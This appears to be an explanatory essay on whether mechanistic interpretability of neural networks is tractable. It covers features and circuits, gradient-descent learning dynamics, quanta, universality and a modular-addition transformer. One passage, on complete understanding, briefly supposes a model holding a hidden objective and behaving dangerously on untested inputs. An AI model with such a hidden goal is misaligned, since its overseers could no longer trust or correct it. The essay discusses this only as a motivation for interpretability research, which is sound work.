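# Whether the learnability of interpretable features makes mechanistic interpretability tractable

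## What is claimed about neural networks, and what would count as understanding one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research in which people try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. The network learns this computation from data, and the engineers who train it typically cannot say how the finished network performs a given task. One argument that researchers can work this out is that if training assembles a network from small parts, each useful on its own, then people may be able to find those parts and recognise what they do.

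### Weights, activations and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, its weights. Its units are neurons, which sit in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation:

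$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming values, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is one more adjustable constant. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Training starts from random weights. The network processes examples, and a formula called the loss, $L$, scores how wrong its answers are. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way:

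$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. It repeats this a great many times. Nothing in the rule mentions concepts, parts or readability, so any recognisable structure in the finished network is a by-product.

Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, as well as layers of ordinary neurons. Every component adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream, which later components take as input.

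### The three claims of 2020

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a group then at OpenAI. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative and compared with the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third turned out badly wrong.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the basic units of these networks and correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If the layer's activations are $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the strength of a feature on a given input is $v_1a_1 + \dots + v_na_n$ for fixed numbers $v_1, \dots, v_n$. A single neuron is the simplest case, with one $v_i$ equal to 1 and the rest 0. The second claim is that weights connect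 features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that each carry out a recognisable computation. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

Curve detectors are an example of what the group meant. These are neurons in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron in the family is tuned to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that the neurons detect curves. Images generated to excite such a neuron as much as possible contained curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. The neurons also responded to artificial curves but not to straight lines. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's response gradually faded and the neuron tuned to the next orientation began to respond.

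The remaining evidence came from the weights. A curve detector gets its input mainly from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The strong positive weights between the two lie along the shape of a curve, while detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. Later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would expect. The group also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the result closely mimicked the original. But they could not rule out that the neurons sometimes respond to something other than curves, and they left many of the smaller weights unexplained.

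This is good evidence about curve detectors, and a demanding standard for a claim about any one feature. The claim about networks in general rests on much less evidence. The group reported spending thousands of hours looking at neurons, and judged that the typical neuron, or sometimes a direction across several neurons, is understandable. They also reported exceptions, such as a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attributed these to superposition, the packing of many features into fewer neurons.

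The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned items), and a node in a circuit. The choice of definition can determine whether features count as understandable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves "feature" for representations that correspond to a concept humans can interpret. Features are then understandable by definition, and the open question is how much of a network consists of them. If a feature is instead any property of the input that the network represents internally, whether people can understand features is an empirical question.

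### The network as a compiled program

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, June 2022) compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering software. A compiler translates code that people can read into binary instructions that they mostly cannot, and a reverse engineer starts from the binary and recovers what the program does. The network's weights correspond to the binary, its architecture to the machine that runs it, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

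The comparison gives a reason to hope that networks can be understood despite their scale. Cataloguing a network's output on every possible input is hopeless, since even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels can take $2^{100}$ forms, about $10^{30}$. Reverse engineers have the same problem with ordinary software, and they get around it by studying the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all its inputs. A network's weights are a finite description too. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people often come to understand those. Olah expected reverse engineering a network to be at least as hard as taking apart a large and complicated program.

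It also shows why weights are hard to interpret. The line `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, which means nothing until someone knows what both activations represent. Olah concluded that researchers must find a way to split the activations into pieces that they can understand separately.

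The analogy between neural networks and compiled programs is weaker than it looks, because a program has variables that a person chose when writing it, and nobody writes a network that way. Olah gave a partial reason to expect meaningful units anyway. Functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons, much as processors that operate on whole bytes encourage programs to store data in whole bytes. He added that many neurons do not line up with single features. The argument therefore needs some other reason to expect a network to divide into meaningful pieces, and the obvious candidate is training by gradient descent.

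### The argument from learnability, in five links

The argument below is a reconstruction from several authors, none of whom sets it out whole.

1. Gradient descent builds a network from parts that are separately useful.
2. People can recognise what those parts represent or do.
3. The same parts recur in networks trained separately.
4. Researchers can locate the parts inside a given network.
5. Together the parts account for the network's behaviour, at a cost that people can bear.

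Olah and colleagues claim that people can recognise the parts and that the parts recur. They also supply half of the last link in the argument, the hope that with enough effort researchers could break statements about a whole model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. Olah's 2022 essay adds that researchers need to locate the parts, and suggests that the effort might be manageable because the weights are a finite description of the network.

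The link about gradient descent has the least support in these founding texts. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways and then merges them, and they wrote that they were somewhat surprised gradient descent could learn this. Cammarata has since proposed one way neurons could acquire their meanings, called recursive generalization, in which a neuron picks up related meanings during training as offshoots of its first one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have mostly described which mechanisms networks learn, and that there is plenty of room for work on how and why those mechanisms form.

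The argument depends on some of the five links more than others. Olah and colleagues thought that the failure of universality would not be fatal, but that researchers would then have to concentrate on a few socially important models and, as they put it, hope that these stop changing every year. Recurrence across models therefore mostly affects how much work is needed, since a part is easier to understand once someone has already understood it elsewhere.

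The other four links must all hold, at least to some degree, so doubts about them compound. Someone who gave each an independent 80% chance would give all four together about 41%. The true figure is probably not a simple product, because the links are matters of degree and tend to hold or fail together (parts that people recognise easily are also easier to locate). Still, someone can be moderately confident in each link and have real doubts about the conclusion. Barez and colleagues write that the field's core hypotheses about how networks represent information are "not yet rigorously proven".

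### Two senses of "learnable"

The argument moves from what a network can learn to what people can learn, but these are different properties. A network can learn something if gradient descent can reach it from the training data, whereas a person can learn something if they can grasp it with a good explanation and some effort.

The two research communities involved even define "feature" in ways that match this split, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) points out. In interpretability a feature is a component that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, usually without a precise mathematical definition. Learning theorists start from a quantity called the neural tangent kernel,

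$$K(x,x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta),\ \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)\rangle,$$

where $f$ is the network and $\theta$ its weights. Roughly, it measures how far a small training step on input $x'$ would also move the output on input $x$. Feature learning, in this sense, happens when the kernel changes during training. The definition is exact, and a network can satisfy it without containing anything a person would recognise. A theorem that gradient descent learns features in the second sense therefore does not show that it learns features in the first.

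The most explicit candidate for bridging this gap is the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define $C_M$ as the set of concepts the machine uses and $C_H$ as the set humans understand. Humans may be able to learn some of the machine's concepts outside $C_H$, with effort or a good translation. Others, which they call alien concepts, might be impossible to put into human terms. In its strong form, the principle holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence whose mechanisms contain implicit explanations, provided it falls within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak form claims this only for most of the important behaviour.

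Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field fails without at least the weak form. If most of the concepts that drive a model are alien, interpretability researchers have nothing to translate them into, and better tools would not help. They advise researchers to consider working on something else if there is a convincing case against the weak form. They give no argument that the principle is true, and they leave the complexity class undefined, so nobody can yet test it as stated.

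They do give a reason to expect some structure. The world contains regularities, training data reflects them, and a network that handles new cases well must have captured some of them. They count a system as structured if it is compressible, meaning that a description shorter than the raw observations can reproduce them. But as they admit, a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) have since derived a condition under which compressing a model's description guarantees explanations that are more concise and closer to human ones.

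Even if true, the principle covers only part of the argument. It implies that an explanation exists that people could understand with enough time, memory aids and other tools. It does not imply that anyone can find the explanation, or that reading it would take less than a thousand years. It also does not apply to whatever a network does by rote memory or by a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks work this way.

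### Three grades of success

How much understanding is enough depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone making a crude intervention on a model can accept a coarser explanation than someone who wants guarantees. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Three grades of understanding are worth separating, because some depend on the five links much more than others.

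The lowest grade of understanding is useful partial insight, which is a tested finding about some part of a network that lets people do something, such as monitor a model or change its behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction in a language model's activations that researchers can use to steer the model towards or away from refusing requests. Finding this direction doesn't show that it fully explains refusal, but researchers don't need a full explanation to use it. Partial insight requires that researchers can recognise and locate some features, but most of the network can remain opaque.

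Describing most components is a much larger undertaking, and corresponds roughly to the weak form of Explanatory Optimism. It is hard to say when someone has done this, partly because it is unclear how to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention one possible measure, variance explained, which is the share of the variation that a description captures. But a rare behaviour can matter a great deal while contributing almost nothing to the variance.

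The other is faithfulness. An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly while describing the wrong process, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires that the intermediate values in the explanation closely match the network's own activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs. There is no agreed test for a valid interpretation, and Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field still lacks a precise notion of one. They instead test whether two models share an interpretation, which doesn't require specifying what it is.

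The highest grade is a complete account that supports guarantees, for example that a model has no hidden objective and will not behave dangerously on untested inputs. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Explaining 99% of a network would not rule out a dangerous behaviour either, if the remaining 1% could produce it. Guarantees therefore require every link to hold almost without exception, and the explanation to be faithful on unfamiliar inputs as well as on the ones researchers studied.

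In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues for aiming this high and describes circuit-tracing work at the AI company Anthropic as giving up some rigour to reach the largest models. Barez and colleagues report that Gao himself thinks current tools fall far short of the coverage and robustness that a comprehensive understanding would require. Researchers disagree about whether safety work needs this level of understanding.

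## Why would gradient descent learn separate, reusable features?

Gradient descent's update rule makes no reference to parts of a network, so if training tends to produce separate parts that the network reuses, the reason must lie in the way many small updates interact with structure in the data. Theorists can analyze that interaction exactly only in networks much simpler than a language model, and the simplest informative case is a network without nonlinear functions.

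### Strong patterns come first

A deep linear network passes its input through several layers of weights with no nonlinear function such as ReLU between them. With one hidden layer, its output is $y = W_2W_1x$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the extra layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. But it does change how the network learns, because the output depends on products of weights, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the size of others.

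Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the course of training for such networks. They used singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and correct outputs in the training data into independent components. Each component pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two go together. In a table of living things and their properties, for instance, a strong component might separate animals from plants and a weaker one birds from fish.

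Let $a$ measure how strongly the first layer of weights carries a component into the hidden layer, and $b$ how strongly the second layer carries it out again. The network has learned the component when $ab = s$. Gradient descent changes the two according to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab),$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor $(s-ab)$ is the remaining error. The other factor means that the weights in each layer grow at a rate proportional to the weights in the other, so growth is very slow while both are small and then feeds on itself. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, their product $u = ab$ follows an S-shaped curve:

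$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

where $u_0$ is its starting value. Setting $u = s/2$ gives the time at which the network has half learned the component:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}.$$

With $u_0 = 0.01$, a component of strength 4 reaches half its final strength at $\frac{\tau}{8}\ln 399 \approx 0.75\tau$. A component of strength 1 takes about three times as long, until $\frac{\tau}{2}\ln 99 \approx 2.30\tau$, and the ratio between these times approaches 4 as the starting weights shrink. When the strong component is half learned, the weak one has reached only about 4% of its final strength. The hidden layer causes this staggering. Without it, the equation would be $\tau\,du/dt = s-u$, and all components, starting from zero, would reach the halfway point together at $0.69\tau$.

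A deep linear network learns the strongest components of its task first. If it has fewer hidden neurons than the task has components, it learns only the strongest ones. The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that keep the components from interfering with one another. In simulations, networks that started from small random weights followed nearly the same learning curves. So did a nonlinear network, though Saxe and colleagues thought this probably depends on the problem.

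This supports the idea that gradient descent learns separate parts, but those parts may be hard to find. Each component has its own direction in the hidden layer, and rotating all the directions together changes neither the outputs nor the learning curves. A researcher who inspects single neurons could therefore see a mix of every component. Olah's argument that ReLU should make features line up with neurons does not apply here, because the network has no ReLU.

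### Staircases and leaps

In the exact solution the components grow side by side and never build on one another. Reuse in the sense that matters for circuits, where a network needs one feature in order to learn the next, requires a nonlinear network. The cleanest results come from a puzzle about random signs. The input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the correct answer depends on only three of them. The network does not know which three. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two possible targets:

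$$g = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, \qquad f = x_1x_2x_3.$$

The longer formula looks harder, and it contains the shorter one as its last term. But gradient descent learns $g$ far more easily.

Gradient descent strengthens the weight on an input only if doing so lowers the average error. The input $x_1$ is useful by itself, because $g$ averages $+1$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $-1$ when $x_1 = -1$. The weights on $x_1$ start to grow immediately. Once some neurons respond to $x_1$, the input $x_2$ becomes useful too. If $x_1 = 1$, the target is $1 + x_2 + x_2x_3$, which averages 2 when $x_2 = 1$ and 0 when $x_2 = -1$. The weights on $x_3$ grow next, because the target is $2 + x_3$ when $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

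The average of $f$ is still zero when $x_1$ is known, or when both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are, so only all three inputs together help predict it. The random starting weights give gradient descent a faint signal. Each weight is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, and the gradient on the weight for $x_1$ is proportional to the product of the weights on $x_2$ and $x_3$, so it is about $1/d$. For an input of 1,000 numbers, that is about a thousandth of the gradient on the same weight under $g$.

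Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn such a target from a number of examples proportional to $d$ only if one can order its terms so that each adds at most one new variable. They also proved the converse, apart from a negligible set of degenerate cases. In follow-up work, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, put a number on how far a target departs from this pattern. Write $S_i$ for the set of variables in the $i$-th term. The leap of a target is

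$$\mathrm{Leap} = \min_{\text{orderings}}\ \max_i\ \bigl|S_i \setminus (S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\bigr|,$$

that is, the largest number of new variables that the network must find at once, if it takes the terms in the most convenient order. When the network sees each example only once, the number of training steps grows roughly as $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}-1,\,1)}$. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column is for methods that only reweight a fixed set of features chosen before they see any data.

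| Target | Leap | Training steps | Steps at $d = 1{,}000$ | Examples needed with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $d$ | thousand | $d^3$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $d^2$ | million | $d^3$ |
| $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 2 | $d$ | thousand | $d^4$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | $d^3$ | billion | $d^4$ |

The last two rows differ by a single intermediate term, which reduces the number of steps from a billion to about a thousand. The fixed-feature methods don't benefit from this term.

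In one simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained 300 neurons on inputs of length 100, with a target whose terms involved 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned the variables in another term. Their proof covers two-layer networks whose layers are trained one after the other, with normally distributed inputs and a particular family of targets. The scaling is a conjecture for ordinary training.

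The exponents also depend on the training procedure. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) reports that a network trained more than once on the same examples can quickly learn some targets that are very slow to learn in a single pass, although targets with a certain symmetry remain hard. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes a different measure of difficulty that is never larger than the one for single-pass training and can be much smaller. So the $d^2$ for $x_1x_2x_3$ holds for one training procedure, and large leaps may be less of an obstacle in practice than the table suggests.

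Even so, staircases are the best theoretical case for reusable parts. A network that learns $g$ first learns to respond to $x_1$, because that reduces the loss immediately, and then needs that response to discover $x_2$. Something similar may be true of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which are useful on their own and which later neurons combine to detect circles and spirals. Cammarata proposes a related kind of growth within a single neuron, called recursive generalization. If large leaps are impractical at realistic sizes, big networks probably learned what they have learned through small ones. But real inputs are not lists of independent coin flips, and nobody knows the leap of a task such as predicting text.

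### Skills as quanta

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that something like this does hold for text. They conjectured that prediction breaks down into discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or does not. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which data call for them follows a power law, $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ for the $k$-th most used. Suppose every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. A network with the first $n$ quanta then has a loss above the achievable minimum of

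$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

The conjecture would explain why the loss of language models falls as a smooth power law as they grow. Models would gain each rare skill suddenly, but there would be so many skills that the average loss falls smoothly. The conjecture would also make interpretability much easier, since understanding a network would mean listing its quanta. The list would be long, though, because Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for language models, and at that rate halving the remaining loss takes roughly 4,000 times as many quanta.

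"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" first checks that its proposed mechanism can work, using a dataset of 500 subtasks, some much rarer than others. Each subtask asks whether three particular bits out of 100 add up to an odd or an even number. A network with one hidden layer learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while its overall loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from language models was much weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on about 10 million tokens (words or fragments of words) across the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to several billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size. On most it fell at several sizes, which fits the conjecture only if most predictions draw on many quanta. They acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that discreteness was probably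 their riskiest assumption.

They also tried to find quanta directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which of the smallest model's weights would change to improve its prediction of each one. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence, but not all did. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and the scaling law predicts −1.08. This is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it, since an uncertainty of 0.2 allows values of $\alpha$ from about 0.04 to 0.44.

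Later evidence for the idea is mixed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, finds that the model predicts well how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the quanta researchers discover often do not correspond to interpretable skills, which is more damaging for interpretability. It also objects that the model treats skills as independent, which leaves out the way skills build on one another in staircases.

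Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in performance come from the scoring, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises smoothly, an all-or-nothing score can still jump. Michaud and colleagues used a continuous loss, so their jumps don't have this cause, but they noted that random variation between training runs could produce some of them. In the experiments in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually built up internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task, so a jump in performance need not mean that the network has just acquired one indivisible part.

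The most developed version of the theory comes from Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, and it drops the assumption that skills are independent. A network acquires next the skill with the highest ratio

$$\omega_q = \frac{p_q}{\kappa_q},$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need the skill and $\kappa_q$ is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. Learning to compute $x^8$ directly may be hard, for example, but it is much easier for a network that can already square numbers.

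Probably the most important experiment on reuse is by Minniti and colleagues, who trained networks on simple tasks and on composite tasks that can be solved by building on the simple ones. When composite tasks appeared only 1.1 times as often as simple ones in the training data, the networks learned the simple tasks first. When composite tasks appeared five times as often, the networks learned most of them first, which suggests they had found direct shortcuts. The target functions were the same in both cases, so gradient descent has no general preference for reusable parts. Whether it produces them depends on how often the parts are useful by themselves in the training data.

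Minniti and colleagues also trained a small transformer to write numbers out in English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They recovered 13 candidate quanta from the record of its training and used them to build a simplified model, which chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. On new examples, 23 of the simplified model's 39 working components matched a short description, such as a particular output word or position, reasonably well. They have not tried the method on ordinary text, and they say one would still have to check whether the recovered units stay the same across training runs.

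### Features with no immediate use

So far a part has had to earn its place by lowering the loss. Language models train by predicting the next token, so one might expect them to represent only what helps with the next token. In fact they represent a good deal more. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, asked where the training signal for these other features comes from. They picked a position in the text and a layer of the transformer, and split the gradient into three portions that add up exactly to the whole:

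- The direct portion runs through the model's internal state at that position to the prediction of the very next token.
- The pre-cached portion runs through the same state and then, by way of attention, to predictions further along.
- The shared portion bypasses that state. It still matters, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a circuit that is useful in one place also runs in all the others.

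To find which portion built a given feature, they trained a model and fitted a linear probe, a simple readout that recovers the feature from the model's activations. They then retrained the model from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, and measured at each step how far each portion moved the feature towards its final form.

Rofin and colleagues mainly studied Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip their opponent's. Earlier researchers had found that a transformer trained only on lists of moves learns an internal representation of the board. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games. They called a square useful if flipping the colour of its disc would change which moves are legal next, and useless otherwise. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the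 gradient contributed.

| Portion of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal for useless squares is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The model learns them anyway, mostly because it uses the same weights at positions where those squares do matter, and partly because they will matter later in the game. But it learns them less well, and probes recovered useful squares more accurately at every layer. This helps explain earlier findings that the model represents the board unreliably, especially for boards that allow the same next moves. The numbers come from a single training run and 16 central squares, so they give little indication of how much another run would differ.

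Other experiments in the paper isolate the effect of the pre-cached signal by blocking it. In one toy task, the model reads a random string and must then output whichever symbol most often followed the letter A. The natural solution is to mark each symbol that comes after an A, then count the marked ones. The marks don't help predict the next random symbol, and models trained without the pre-cached signal got the first answer right only 76% of the time, against 99% for ordinary models. On simple children's stories, blocking the signal raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but left the model's representation of grammar largely intact.

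The idea that gradient descent builds a network from separately useful parts therefore requires a broad sense of "useful", because a feature may help several words later, or only at other positions in the text. Sharing weights across positions strongly encourages reuse, and is perhaps the most concrete pressure towards it in a transformer. It also means that a researcher may find a feature at a position where it does nothing for the next prediction and so has no local purpose to discover.

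### Learning without readable parts

A network can also lower its loss without learning new features. If its weights change very little during training, one can approximate it by a straight-line expansion around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Training then only reweights the quantities $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which the random initial weights fixed before training. Theorists call this the lazy regime. In the opposite case, called the rich or feature-learning regime, internal representations change substantially during training.

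Whether gradient descent learns separate features can depend on a single scaling factor. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* demonstrates this with a network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by a small number (0.1), its neurons' weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the smaller network uses. When the multiplier is large (30), the loss still falls, but the weights barely move, and someone looking for the three directions would not find them.

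There are good reasons to think that large models learn features. A lazy network is one of the fixed-feature methods in the table of staircases, so it cannot use intermediate terms. Lazy models also tend to need more data than real networks, and engineers now have recipes for scaling up networks while keeping them in the rich regime. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, may be an exception, because some recent evidence suggests it is close to the lazy regime. If so, fine-tuning mostly puts existing features to new uses, which would help anyone who had already identified them.

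A network can also do without general-purpose parts by memorising its training examples. In grokking, which researchers have studied in small networks that learn modular addition, a network memorises first and finds a general method only much later. Until then, it is mostly a lookup table. A model can also have a general method for some inputs but not others. In Minniti and colleagues' number-naming task, a transformer got 85% of a balanced set of numbers exactly right but only 62% of those with internal zeros, such as 3002. Few of its 300 training examples would have taught it to handle internal zeros.

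Even where gradient descent learns separate features, none of these theorems implies that people can interpret them. The parts in the theorems are components of a correlation matrix, variables in a formula, or skills that a theorist has assumed to exist. They look interpretable in the experiments largely because the experimenters put interpretable parts into the data. For example, a network that learns $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$ is easy to follow because its task consists of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. To extend the conclusion to a language model, we must assume that text also divides into pieces that people would recognise, and that those pieces are the ones that each reduce the training loss on their own. This is plausible for grammar and for many facts, since people wrote the text, but much less clear for statistical regularities that a model uses and no writer was aware of.

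Current theory cannot settle whether gradient descent should learn separate, reusable features. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, networks in solvable models learn some components of a task before others, and ordinary nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first. But there is no unified theory of networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their data. Interpretability's working assumptions, such as that features are directions and that each is active on only a few inputs, have not yet been derived from training and data. The paper lists a formal definition of "feature" and a theory of the structure in natural data as open problems. It also leaves open whether the sparse features that interpretability researchers report result from a general tendency of training towards simple functions.

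## Do networks trained separately learn the same features?

Two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights end up with completely different weights. Interpretability researchers hope that such networks still learn similar features and circuits. If so, what researchers learn from one network will help them understand the next, and lessons from small networks will carry over to large ones. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if networks don't learn similar features and circuits, researchers should shift towards automated methods that work directly on the models people use.

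"Universality" can mean that separately trained networks have similar geometry, the same features, or the same circuits, and each claim needs different evidence. Two networks have similar geometry if inputs that produce nearby activations in one also do so in the other. They have the same features if both represent the same properties of the input, and the same circuits if they also compute with those features in the same way. Networks with similar geometry may not share a single neuron, because rotating all of a network's activations together leaves the distances between them unchanged. Two networks can also share features but compute with them differently.

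### A network that adds on a circle

The best understood case is a small one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it got nearly all the others right too.

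The algorithm it learned is a bit like reading a clock. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_ka$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 113 to $a$ brings the angle back to where it started, so the circle takes care of the remainder. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$
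$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) + \cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

Call these two results $p$ and $q$. The network then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$p\cos(w_kc) + q\sin(w_kc) = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the right answer. This last step needs no further nonlinear computation, because $\cos(w_kc)$ and $\sin(w_kc)$ are fixed numbers for each $c$ and can sit in the weights. The multiplications in the first two identities are the hard part, and the attention heads and neurons perform them.

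For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With $k = 1$, each step round the circle is about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their (cosine, sine) pairs are (−0.223, −0.975) and (−0.901, −0.434). The identities combine these into a cosine of about −0.22 and a sine of about 0.975, which is the point at 102.9°, the position of 2. The table shows the score for each candidate with one frequency, with another, and with both added together.

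| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone finds the right answer, but using both raises the right answer's lead over the nearest wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Using more than one frequency matters much more with 113 numbers on the circle, because a single frequency would always give some wrong answer a score of 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

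Nanda and colleagues first checked this account against the weights and activations. The table that converts numbers into activations had substantial weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, made up almost all of the matrix from the neurons to the output scores. Along those directions, the neurons' activations followed $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, which explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

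They then tested the account by ablation. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting everything from the output except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the account left out were slightly harming performance. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by guessing evenly over all 113 answers.

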